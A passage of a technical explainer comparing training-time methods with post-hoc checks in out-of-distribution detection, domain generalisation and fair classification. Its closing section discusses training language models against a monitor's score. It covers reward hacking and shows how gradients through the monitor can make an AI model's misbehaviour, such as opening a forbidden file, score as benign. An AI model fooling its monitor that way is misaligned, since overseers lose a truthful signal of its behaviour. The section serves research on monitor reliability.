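Both reductions are relative to other forms of conformal training. A team deciding whether to retrain needs to know how much smaller the sets would be than those from an ordinary cross-entropy network with split conformal prediction applied afterwards. Stutz and colleagues made that comparison and found smaller average sets with conformal training. But a 20% gain over an earlier training method does not imply the same gain over applying split conformal prediction to the ordinary network, so the team should measure that difference on its own data.

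The average set size also doesn't show which sets shrank. If conformal training shrinks sets of three signs to two, the average improves, but a car that acts only on single-sign sets gets no benefit. For this car, a useful comparison would use the share of photographs that get a single sign and the error rate among them.

Whichever training method the team uses, it has to set the threshold again on held-out data once the weights are final. Thresholds from training have no guarantee and tend to be too low, because the network is more confident on photographs it trained on. Suppose the threshold from the training photographs is 0.4, but new photographs need 0.7 to reach 90% coverage. Reusing 0.4 would leave out every true sign with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

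The guarantee therefore comes entirely from the post-hoc step, and it is the same 90% for a network trained with cross-entropy. Conformal training can affect only the size of the sets. If conditions change and the guarantee fails, the team can restore coverage by resetting the threshold on labelled photographs from the new conditions, without retraining the network.

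## Unfamiliar and shifted inputs: training for them or detecting them

The conformal guarantee fails when conditions change, and the right response depends on the change. Suppose the traffic-sign classifier is trained to recognize 43 types of sign, and a city introduces a new one for electric scooters. The new sign is an unknown class, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong and the car needs an alarm. A stop sign partly covered by snow is a familiar class under changed conditions. The right answer is still "stop", and ideally the classifier gives it without an alarm. In both cases, developers can either change the training or add a detector to the finished network.

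### Training with example outliers

Outlier exposure shows the classifier pictures of things outside its classes during training and rewards it for being unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add one term to the usual cross-entropy:

L = E[−log f_y(x)] + λ E[H(U; f(x′))]

The first average runs over labelled photographs x with true sign y, and the second over outliers x′. H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the k classes and the classifier's output, −(1/k) Σ log f_c(x′). It reaches its minimum, log k, when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With three signs, an outlier with logits of (4, 1, 0) has a cross-entropy of 2.40, above the minimum of 1.10, so training pushes its top probability down from 0.94 towards 0.33. After training, the monitor still applies a threshold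 to the largest softmax probability.

Hendrycks and colleagues started from trained image classifiers and, in most experiments, trained them for ten more passes through the data. They chose λ = 0.5 so that accuracy hardly changed. For CIFAR-10, the training outliers came from a large collection of web images, and the test outliers were of other kinds. AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the outliers, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 73.1% to 87.9%.

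Some of this ability carried over to very different images. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis. But when the researchers made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

### Regularisers that need no outliers

Other methods change the training without using example outliers. LogitNorm, one of the simplest, targets the overconfidence that cross-entropy encourages. Doubling the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) cuts the loss from 0.07 to 0.003, although the network has learned nothing new about the sign. LogitNorm divides the logits by their overall length before computing the loss, so both sets give the same loss and scaling up the logits no longer reduces it.

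Another method, RotPred, rotates training images and trains the network to predict the angle as a second task. This may force the network to learn more about the shape of familiar objects than it needs to tell the classes apart.

Detectors for a trained network use the softmax probabilities, logits or features that it already computes. Besides the softmax threshold and distance scores described earlier, they include ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing a score, and ASH, which removes some activations and rescales the rest.

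### The first OpenOOD comparison

Researchers used to choose their own test sets for new detectors, which made the results hard to compare. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put 35 methods from several fields into one code base. It divided the unknown classes into near ones, such as other everyday objects, and far ones, such as textures or handwritten digits.

Yang and colleagues found that post-hoc methods generally did better than training methods that used no extra data. This pattern fits typical methods better than the best ones. For near classes on CIFAR-10, the best training method had an AUROC of 92.5% and the best post-hoc method 90.5%, but the worst training method scored 36.6%, well below chance. On CIFAR-100, the best post-hoc method scored 81.0% and the best training method 78.4%. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once and did not test the training methods on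 ImageNet, so the evidence for a general rule was weak.

The comparison was also flawed because some classes appeared both among the training outliers and in the test. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. The overlap should have raised outlier exposure's score, yet it scored only 76.4% for near classes on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.9% for a plain softmax threshold.

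A second flaw probably explains the low score. The training outliers were the entire training set of Tiny ImageNet, which contains images of everyday objects, including some of the familiar classes. The extra loss term therefore trained the classifier to have low confidence on objects it was supposed to recognise. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure cut the classifier's accuracy from 77.1% to 51.4%.

### What version 1.5 found

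Zhang and colleagues built a cleaner set of 597 outlier classes for the CIFAR tests, none of which overlapped with the familiar classes or the test outliers. Outlier exposure now scored 94.8% for near classes on CIFAR-10, the best result on that test. They also changed other parts of the benchmark and averaged three training runs on the smaller datasets, so the cleaner outliers may not account for the whole improvement.

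The table shows the best AUROC in each group. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, and ImageNet-1K has all 1,000.

| Familiar classes | Unknown classes | Best post-hoc method | Best training method without outliers | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.6% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 93.5% | 96.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 81.1% | 80.9% | 88.3% |
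| ImageNet-200 | Far | 93.9% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 78.2% | 76.5% | Not tested |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 95.7% | 92.2% | Not tested |

Training without outliers beats post-hoc methods by two or three points on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K post-hoc methods lead by about two points for near classes and more than three for far ones. The ImageNet-1K comparison favours post-hoc methods partly because it covers 19 of them and only seven training methods, and the best of 19 tends to look better than the best of seven even if the methods are equally good on average. The comparison also favours them because the researchers adapted an existing ImageNet network for 30 passes, instead of training one from scratch, where no official version of a trained network was available.

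Outlier exposure has the largest lead in the table, at seven points for near classes on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the test sets. For far classes on ImageNet-200, where the outliers were less similar, outlier exposure scored 89.0%, slightly below a plain softmax threshold on an ordinary network (90.1%). A team that adds a few hundred foreign road signs as outliers should expect to detect other road signs better, but has little reason to expect the same for advertisements.

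Training methods can be combined with detectors, though some combinations make detection worse. AugMix trains a classifier on images made by mixing several altered versions of each original. On ImageNet-1K, it raised the near-class AUROC of the ASH detector from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest score in the comparison, and raised the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. With a softmax threshold, AUROC rose by only 1.5 points. RegMixup, which blends training images, lowered ASH's near-class AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 82.4% to 79.4%, even though accuracy rose.

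### When a more accurate classifier is harder to monitor

Many researchers expected better classifiers to be better at detecting unknown classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested this with 56 ResNet-50 image networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They applied 21 post-hoc detectors to each network and measured performance on eight sets of unfamiliar images.

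Average detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below this point and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below this point had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and often lowers accuracy. The rise may therefore reflect this kind of training as much as accuracy itself.

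The average decline is small, but some detectors got much worse. The table shows results for ReAct when the unfamiliar images were photographs of plants. The last column gives the error rate on one kind of image, familiar or unfamiliar, when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other kind correctly. Random guessing would give an error rate of 95%.

| Training recipe | Classifier accuracy | ReAct error rate |
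|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 88.6% |

MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. TorchVision 2 combines both with label smoothing and other regularisation.

In the standard network, familiar images produce fairly constant average activations in the late layer where ReAct operates, while unfamiliar images produce lower but more variable ones. ReAct clips the high values, which makes the two groups easier to separate. Strong regularisation largely removes the differences that ReAct was designed to use, although the classifier can still identify familiar objects. The features shrink and occupy fewer dimensions, and many more of them are close to zero. The largest logits also fall into a narrower range, where familiar and unfamiliar images overlap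 more.

Detectors based on distances or feature statistics are less sensitive to these changes. One of them, GRAM, compares correlations between activations in several layers. It ranked second overall, and its average AUROC across the networks was only 1.7 points below its result on the standard network. In version 1.5 of OpenOOD, however, GRAM was among the weakest methods, with 61.7% for near classes on ImageNet-1K. Krumpl and colleagues used additional test sets and a different implementation that follows the original design. A detector's poor benchmark result can therefore be partly due to its implementation.

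In an analysis of variation in AUROC, the pairing of detector and network accounted for 21%, the choice of network alone for 10% and the choice of detector alone for 7%. A team that changes the training recipe therefore has to test the detector again, even if the architecture and training data are the same and accuracy has gone up. Setting a new threshold isn't enough, because no threshold would make ReAct useful on the TorchVision 2 network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about networks that keep learning new classes, since methods that preserve old knowledge can change the features a detector uses.

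The study used one architecture, apart from a small check on four vision transformers, which also showed no benefit from higher accuracy. Its results are stronger evidence for retesting than for any particular ranking of detectors.

### Unknown classes and misread signs

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well three detectors separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar classes. The softmax threshold had an average AUROC of 84.8% across the networks, the nearest-neighbour distance 63.2% and GRAM 50.0%, which is no better than chance.

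GRAM's score does not depend on whether the network classified a familiar image correctly, which is an advantage for finding unknown classes. It separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of about 90%, whether the network had classified the familiar images correctly or misclassified them. The softmax threshold scored 91% for the correctly classified images but only 68% for the misclassified ones, because low confidence can mean either a hard familiar image or an unknown object. For a car that has to detect both misread signs and new signs, it makes sense to run both detectors and measure their combined false alarm rate.

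Some unknown classes may be impossible to detect from the classifier's output. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a linear classifier under simplifying assumptions, including that each class forms a round cloud of points. After training, the classifier responds only to directions in which the class centres differ.

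Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each photograph, the redness of the sign and the brightness of its background, and was trained on two signs with centres at (1, 0) and (3, 0). It learns to use redness and ignore brightness, so an unknown object centred at (3, 9) gives the same outputs as the second sign, despite its much brighter background. Long and colleagues give dog breeds as a practical case. ImageNet has many breeds as separate classes, so a network trained on it has to learn the features that distinguish them and may detect a new breed. CIFAR-10 has a single "dog" class, so a network trained on it doesn't need to learn those features.

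They extend the argument to nonlinear networks, but only under further assumptions that real photographs don't meet, such as independent inputs. A real network's early layers may also keep information that its output has lost, which is a reason to try detectors that read several layers. The argument also suggests that outlier exposure can help because it trains the network to respond to differences that don't matter for the familiar classes.

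### Familiar signs in bad weather

The standard tests leave out familiar objects in changed conditions, such as a stop sign in snow. Zhang and colleagues added blurred and noisy photographs, drawings and newly collected images of ImageNet's classes, and counted them all as familiar. The near-class AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. For the softmax threshold, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors often flagged images of familiar classes as unknown when only the conditions had changed.

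Training with AugMix reduced this problem a little. It raised the softmax threshold's AUROC to 63.1%. It also raised the AUROC of SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class, from 61.2% to 69.7%.

But some alarms counted as false in this test would be useful, because the ordinary network classified only 54.4% of the enlarged familiar set correctly. Classifying more of these photographs correctly would be even better, but that requires changing how the network is trained.

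### A distance between datasets as a loss term

One approach tries to make the network's features look the same in different conditions. If day and night photographs produce the same distribution of features, the hope is that a rule learned by day will also work at night. The loss is

L(w) = R(w) + λ D(h(day), h(night))

where R is the ordinary loss, h computes the features, and D measures how far apart the two sets of features are. The distance has to be between features, because a distance between raw pixels does not depend on the weights and has no gradient with respect to them.

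Three distances are common:

- CORAL compares how the features vary together. It computes the covariance matrix of each set and adds up the squared differences between their entries. Many versions also compare the averages.
- MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar the features are within each set and between the sets. Its square is E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b), where a and a′ come from one set, b and b′ from the other, and k is a similarity function that is often close to 1 for near points and 0 for distant ones.
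- The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. For a single feature, this means sorting both sets, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps.

Suppose one feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 by day and 4, 5 and 6 at night. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets is 3. CORAL without averages gives 0, because both sets have the same spread. With the similarity function exp(−(a − b)²/2), squared MMD is 1.06. If the night values move to 14, 15 and 16, the Wasserstein distance grows to 13, but squared MMD only reaches 1.27. Its gradient there is practically zero, so training gets almost no signal to bring the sets together. Developers often add several similarity functions of different widths to avoid this.

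Each training step takes a batch from both conditions, computes R on the labelled photographs and D on the two sets of features, and updates the weights with the combined gradient. The batches have to be large enough to estimate D well. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and 32 photographs per condition give only a rough estimate of them. Estimating the Wasserstein distance in many dimensions usually requires a second network, which makes training slower and less stable.

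### The data these penalties need

If the team has photographs from the new condition, it doesn't have to label them, because the distance D uses only features. This approach, called domain adaptation, suits a car maker with plenty of unlabelled night footage. The team can also use the same distances as alarms in service, as the SafeML method does. But if the network was trained to produce similar features for day and night, an alarm that uses those features may no longer detect the difference.

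Matching the features can do harm when the mix of signs also changes. Suppose stop signs make up 10% of the daytime photographs and 2% of the night ones. If the two sets of features have exactly the same distribution, the classifier must label the same share of each set "stop". A classifier that is perfect by day will then label 10% of the night photographs "stop", so it will get at least 8% of the night photographs wrong, even though the penalty D can be zero.

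A future shift is even harder to train for, because nobody can draw a batch from it. Before the first snowfall, the team has no h(snow) to put into the formula. It can only collect several known conditions, such as day, night and rain, and penalise the distances between them, which is called domain generalisation. This assumes that features that stay the same across the known conditions will also stay the same in snow, and the team cannot check that assumption from the loss. When a team knows which misleading cue the network uses, it can penalise reliance on that cue directly.

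### Whether the penalties beat ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that gave every method the same network, data and amount of tuning. Each dataset covers several conditions; one contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. The researchers trained on all but one condition, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each condition.

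When settings were chosen using only the training conditions, ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy over seven datasets, CORAL 67.5% and MMD 63.3%. Much of MMD's deficit came from the largest dataset, where it scored 23.4% and ordinary training scored 40.9%. None of the 14 algorithms beat ordinary training by more than about a point on average. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, often against weaker baselines or with different ways of choosing settings.

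*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested shifts from real applications. One task was to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models trained in the ordinary way were 70.3% accurate there, and models trained with CORAL were 59.5% accurate, although both were above 90% on new images from the training hospitals. Results varied by several points between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there was no sign that CORAL helped.

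Scores on DomainBed's datasets have since risen a great deal, mainly with networks pretrained on huge collections of web images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) divided the test images by how well the pretrained network already matched each image with its label. Recent methods did well on the images it matched well, but every method tested struggled on the rest. Much of the apparent progress therefore depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

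The benchmarks may also be a poor test of the penalties. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, point out that on most of them, models that are more accurate in the training conditions are also more accurate in the new conditions. This suggests that the misleading cues in the training data still work in the test, so removing them does not improve a model's score. This weakens the case against the penalties but is not evidence that they work.

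Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization*, still describe ordinary training on the pooled data as hard to beat, but argue that this holds mainly when the right answer for a given input stays the same across conditions. When the right answer depends on the condition, they found that giving the model information about the condition worked better than pooling. A distance penalty does nearly the opposite, since it is meant to remove that information.

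For the car, ordinary training should come first, using photographs from as many conditions as possible, a strong pretrained network and altered images such as AugMix's. CORAL takes little extra code and is worth trying if the mix of signs is similar across conditions. The trial should leave one whole condition, such as rain, out of both training and the choice of λ, then compare the accuracy of CORAL and ordinary training on that condition over several runs, since a gain of one point is easily within the variation between runs.

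## Fairness limits: constraints during training or thresholds afterwards

CORAL and similar penalties are meant to make a model's features alike by day and by night. Fairness limits do something similar for groups of people, but usually with error rates instead of features. A lender's model might, for example, reject 10% of the men who would have repaid a loan and 20% of the women. Developers can constrain these rates during training, or train as usual and then set a separate threshold for each group. A test of 11,000 models found no advantage for training-time methods in the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, although *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the common view that they typically give the best one.

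### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the standard known as equalized odds. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for an approval and A for the applicant's group. A classifier satisfies equalized odds when, for any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of repayers who get a loan) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get one). The size of a violation is the larger of the gaps between groups in these two rates. A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, but if the groups repay at different rates, it fails demographic parity, an older standard that requires the same approval rate in every group.

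### An example with two groups

Suppose a model gives loan applicants a high, medium or low score. Each group has 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Group A, would default | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Group B, would repay | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Group B, would default | 10 | 10 | 80 |

If the lender approves only applicants with high scores, 90% of the people who would repay get a loan in group A, but only 50% do in group B. Among people with medium scores, 75% would repay in group B, compared with 40% in group A. Approving medium scores in group B therefore makes the decisions both more accurate and more equal. The true positive rates become 90% in group A and 80% in group B, and the false positive rates become 10% and 20%.

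To close the remaining gap, the lender has to make worse decisions about group A without benefiting group B. It can approve a random 80% of the people in group A with medium or high scores and reject the rest, which gives both groups rates of 80% and 20%.

| Rule | Violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Approve high scores only | 40 points | 80% |
| Most accurate threshold for each group | 10 points | 85% |
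| Best rule with a violation of at most 5 points | 5 points | 82.5% |
| Exact equalized odds | 0 | 80% |

Hardt and colleagues point out that the group with the worst predictions limits performance for everyone, which gives the lender a reason to collect better data about that group. The random decisions are harder to defend, since two applicants from the same group with the same score can get different decisions. Equalizing only the true positive rate, a weaker standard called equal opportunity, avoids random decisions when scores are continuous. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule in that case is one threshold per group.

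### Constraining the training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the limit into training with Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable penalty weights described earlier. Each group has separate multipliers for a rate that is too high and a rate that is too low. Training runs in rounds:

1. The algorithm converts the multipliers into a weight for every training example.
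2. It trains a new classifier on the weighted examples, using any learning method that accepts weights.
3. It measures the rates in each group and raises the multipliers for the limits that the classifier violates.

The result is a collection of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each prediction. It doesn't need the applicant's group as an input.

In the loan example, suppose the classifier approves too few repayers in group B, and λ is the multiplier for the limit this violates. If the other multipliers are zero, each repayer in group B has weight 1 + 2λ and each repayer in group A has weight 1 − 2λ. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8. With λ above 0.5, the weight for repayers in group A is negative, and the algorithm trains the classifier to reject them even though they would repay. So a strict limit can make decisions about group A worse, as the random rejections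 did.

### Eleven thousand models

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 1,000 models in each of 11 scenarios, using six datasets. Five datasets came from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. They used each twice, once with four racial groups and once with the two largest. The sixth dataset came from a survey of medical spending.

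Each set of 1,000 models covered 20 algorithms with 50 random settings per algorithm. Four were ordinary learning methods: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these with five fairness methods. Two of the five alter the training data and three constrain training, including two versions of the method by Agarwal and colleagues.

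Cruz and Hardt picked the most accurate model on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then set a separate score threshold for each group at every level of fairness violation, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on test data. In all 11 scenarios, the thresholded model matched or beat every other model at the same level of violation, within the 95% confidence intervals.

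Ordinary training doesn't always produce the best scores, though. With four groups, the most accurate model on three of the five census datasets came from a fairness method. Two of these models came from a method that removes correlations with race from the data, and one came from constrained training. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores, and suggest that the extra computation some of them use may be one reason. A team with time to spare could therefore include a few such models among its candidates and still set the thresholds afterwards.

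Some scenarios are also weaker tests than others. With two groups, the most accurate model on two of the census datasets had a violation below one percentage point before correction, leaving almost nothing to correct. The medical dataset was much smaller than the others and gave wide confidence intervals.

The method by Agarwal and colleagues took 10 to 100 times as long to fit as plain gradient boosting. FairGBM, which adds constraints directly to gradient boosting, took a little longer than the plain version. Finding the group thresholds usually took a few seconds once the model had scored the data.

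### Unprocessing and the errors it corrects

Many earlier papers had reported that their methods beat thresholding. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to two errors in the comparisons.

One problem in comparing bias correction during training with correction afterwards is that the base models may be unequal. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) compares neural networks trained with a bias penalty to post-processed versions of CatBoost, a gradient boosting program. On one income dataset the networks did worse, mainly because even the best network performed far below CatBoost before any correction. On a bank marketing dataset, where the base models were closer in performance, the networks did better. Such results depend more on the base models than on when bias is corrected.

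Training-time methods usually leave some violation of the fairness limit, while the standard thresholding procedure removes all of it but reduces accuracy. The limit a developer sets can also be smaller than the gap a method actually allows. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, one version of the method by Agarwal and colleagues allows a gap between two groups of up to twice the bound the developer sets. The method compares each group with the overall rate, and two groups can lie on opposite sides of it.

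Cruz and Hardt corrected for slack with a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted violation. They also introduced unprocessing to correct for unequal base models. It takes a model trained under a fairness limit and resets its group thresholds for accuracy alone, which shows how good the model's scores are without the limit.

Suppose a constrained loan model has an accuracy of 83% and a violation of 5 points. That is three points more accurate than exact thresholding, but only half a point more accurate than thresholding with the same 5-point violation, which gives 82.5%. Unprocessing helps explain the remaining half point. If it raises the constrained model's accuracy to 86%, above the ordinary model's 85%, then the constrained model has better scores, and the lender can apply group thresholds to those. If it raises accuracy only to 84%, then the constraint has achieved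 a trade-off that thresholds on the ordinary model could not, despite less accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt found no clear case of the latter.

The same approach works for other checks. Feng and colleagues did something similar when they kept SelectiveNet's classifier and replaced its selection head with a softmax threshold. A fair comparison of a training-time check with a post-hoc one should follow these rules:

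- Give both sides the same data, the same choice of model types and the same effort in tuning.
- Compare them at the same measured violation, coverage or false alarm rate.
- Remove the check from the model trained with it, add the post-hoc check instead, and measure again.
- Choose thresholds on data that neither model trained on, and report results on a third set.
- Report how many cases each rate rests on.

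Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, shows what can happen when a test breaks the last two rules. In a small dataset of student grades, a random forest's positive prediction rates for boys and girls differed by 24 percentage points. Group thresholds chosen on the training data increased the gap to 36 points, because the forest had fitted those students perfectly. Thresholds chosen on held-out students reduced it to less than one point. In COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, one model had an equalized-odds violation of 100 points, but the test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Without these two groups, the violation was about 30 points.

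Narla also found that thresholds increased the gap in three of the four cases where it started below 5 points. The procedure also changed the accuracy measure when it added the limit, so the limit may not be the only cause. Still, a team should measure the gap before trying to correct it.

### Why the proofs don't conflict

Hardt and colleagues proved that group thresholds, randomized where necessary, are optimal if the score is the true probability P(Y = 1 | X, A), where X is everything the lender knows about the applicant besides the group A. Statisticians call this score Bayes-optimal. Among people in the same group with the same true probability, the remaining details in X don't help predict who will repay, so a classifier that uses them can do no better than a rule that uses only the score and the group.

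Real scores only estimate the ideal score, but small inaccuracies add a limited amount to the error rate. Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the share above a given threshold may differ between the real score and the ideal one. If that difference never exceeds d for any group, outcome or threshold, the best group thresholds on the real score give an error rate at most 2√2·d above the lowest possible under equalized odds. With d = 0.01, that is about 2.8 percentage points.

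*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where post-hoc correction leaves a classifier no more accurate than guessing. In one version, half of all applicants repay, group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, and a single feature X matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0. A correction that receives only this answer and the group cannot use X. It can equalize the two groups' error rates, as equalized odds requires, only by ignoring both inputs, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Approving everyone with X = 1 would satisfy equalized odds with an accuracy of 80%.

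The problem disappears if the correction receives the true probabilities instead of the yes-or-no answer:

| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Group 0 | 31% | 3% |

Thresholds of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 approve exactly the people with X = 1. The probabilities still contain the information about X that the yes-or-no answer lost.

*Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) proves that training under the fairness limit does at least as well as correcting a finished classifier. The proof is about correcting yes-or-no answers, and the paper explains that it doesn't contradict the result for Bayes-optimal scores. The proof also assumes that training finds the best solution, which real training may not do. In the paper's experiment with logistic regression, post-hoc correction had the smallest violation of the methods compared, but not the lowest error.

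Woodworth and colleagues give a second example that full scores don't solve. A linear model that can use only one input uses the group and ignores X, so its scores contain no information about X. Training under the limit would make it use X. A training-time constraint is therefore most likely to help when models are small or heavily restricted, as with the special losses for precision and recall. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting on large tables produces nearly Bayes-optimal scores, which would explain why they found no counterexample.

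### Images and missing group labels

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and left images and text for later work. Their thresholds also require data on each person's group when the system makes a prediction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, drop that requirement. They developed a training-time method and a post-hoc method, and proved that both approach the best possible trade-off as the data grow and the estimates improve. The post-hoc method uses a second model to estimate each person's group. For demographic parity, it replaces the probability η of each answer with

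β(x) = η(x) + Σ_a λ_a (1 − p_a(x)/ω_a)

where p_a(x) is the estimated probability that person x belongs to group a, ω_a is that group's share of the population, and λ_a is a correction fitted separately for each answer. The system gives the answer with the highest β. Suppose a group makes up half the population, its λ for "approve" is 0.1, and the other group's is zero. Someone with an 80% chance of belonging to the first group has their approval score lowered by 0.06, and someone with a 20% chance has it raised by 0.06. Poor estimates of group membership weaken the fairness guarantee.

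Zhang and colleagues tested their training-time and post-hoc methods on three tabular datasets and on CelebA's photographs of faces, and each generally did better than earlier methods of its type. But they evaluated the two types separately, so the results don't show which is better for images. On two of the tabular datasets, using both methods together usually gave results between those of each method alone. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) solves a similar problem for models that predict a number, using a correction step that needs no labelled outcomes.

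Other evidence is narrower. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested reweighted sampling and an equalized-odds constraint on medical images, and bias in chest X-ray classification tended to fall only slightly. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) studied models trained on synthetic tables, which contain artificial records with noise added to protect people's privacy. Post-hoc correction was the most reliable approach for these models, although one of the three post-hoc methods gave erratic results.

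### Legal limits on group thresholds

With group thresholds, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. In lending, hiring and other regulated fields, this may be unlawful, even if the purpose is to equalize error rates. Narla lists US laws that may apply to automated decisions, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for loans, but leaves open how they apply to a particular system. A lender needs legal advice before it chooses a method.

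Removing race or sex from the model's inputs does not ensure equal error rates, because other features can reveal a person's group. If the law rules out separate thresholds for each group, the method by Agarwal and colleagues is an obvious alternative because it uses group labels only during training, though the law may not allow that use either.

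## Using a monitor's score to train the model it monitors

A monitor computes its score from the model's own outputs or activations. Training the model on that score changes those outputs or activations, so the score can improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure does not. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A fairness constraint is more secure because it compares the model's decisions with outcomes and group labels, which training can't change.

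### Goodhart's law in numbers

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states the law in terms of probability. Suppose a team cares about property A and notices that models with property B usually have A. If the team then optimises for B, its models may be no more likely to have A than before.

In the post's example, a team has a list of training methods, each of which produces a well-behaved model 10% of the time. It also has a test that 90% of well-behaved models pass and 90% of badly behaved ones fail. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 well-behaved ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 others. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being well behaved.

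The team could add to the loss a penalty for failing the test. If a small change to the weights is enough to pass without improving behaviour, nearly every model will pass, and the share of well-behaved ones will still be about 10%. Or the team could use the test only after training, discard any model that fails and train another with a different method. The model it keeps then has a 50% chance of being well behaved.

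Saving the test means training more models. Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so the team would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes. Saving the test also helps less when good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are well behaved and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, the chance that a passing model is well behaved rises to just 2%. The 10% figure for training on the test is an assumption about how easily a model can pass without behaving better, and according to the post, calculation can't settle this. Experiments have since tested the assumption, with mixed results.

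### Attached and detached scores

Most of these experiments train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes an output, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to write outputs that get high rewards. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. To discourage it, developers can subtract a monitor's score from the reward, which has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss.

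Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguish two routes by which the score can change the weights. Write τ for an output, π(τ) for the probability that the model produces it and c(τ) for the monitor's score. The penalty is the average score, ω = E[c(τ)], and, with one score per output, its gradient has two terms:

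∇ω = E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇c(τ)]

The first term changes how often the model produces each output, and the second changes the score of a given output by changing the activations that the monitor reads. If the score is attached, gradients flow through the monitor into those activations, so training uses both terms. If the score is detached, training treats it as a fixed number and uses only the first term.

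Suppose a model opens a forbidden file in half of its attempts, and the monitor scores those attempts 0.9 and the others 0.1, so the average score is 0.5. The first term can lower the average by making the model open the file less often. If the model opens it in 25% of attempts, the average falls to 0.3. The second term can lower the average to 0.1 by changing the activations so that every attempt scores 0.1, even if the model still opens the file half the time.

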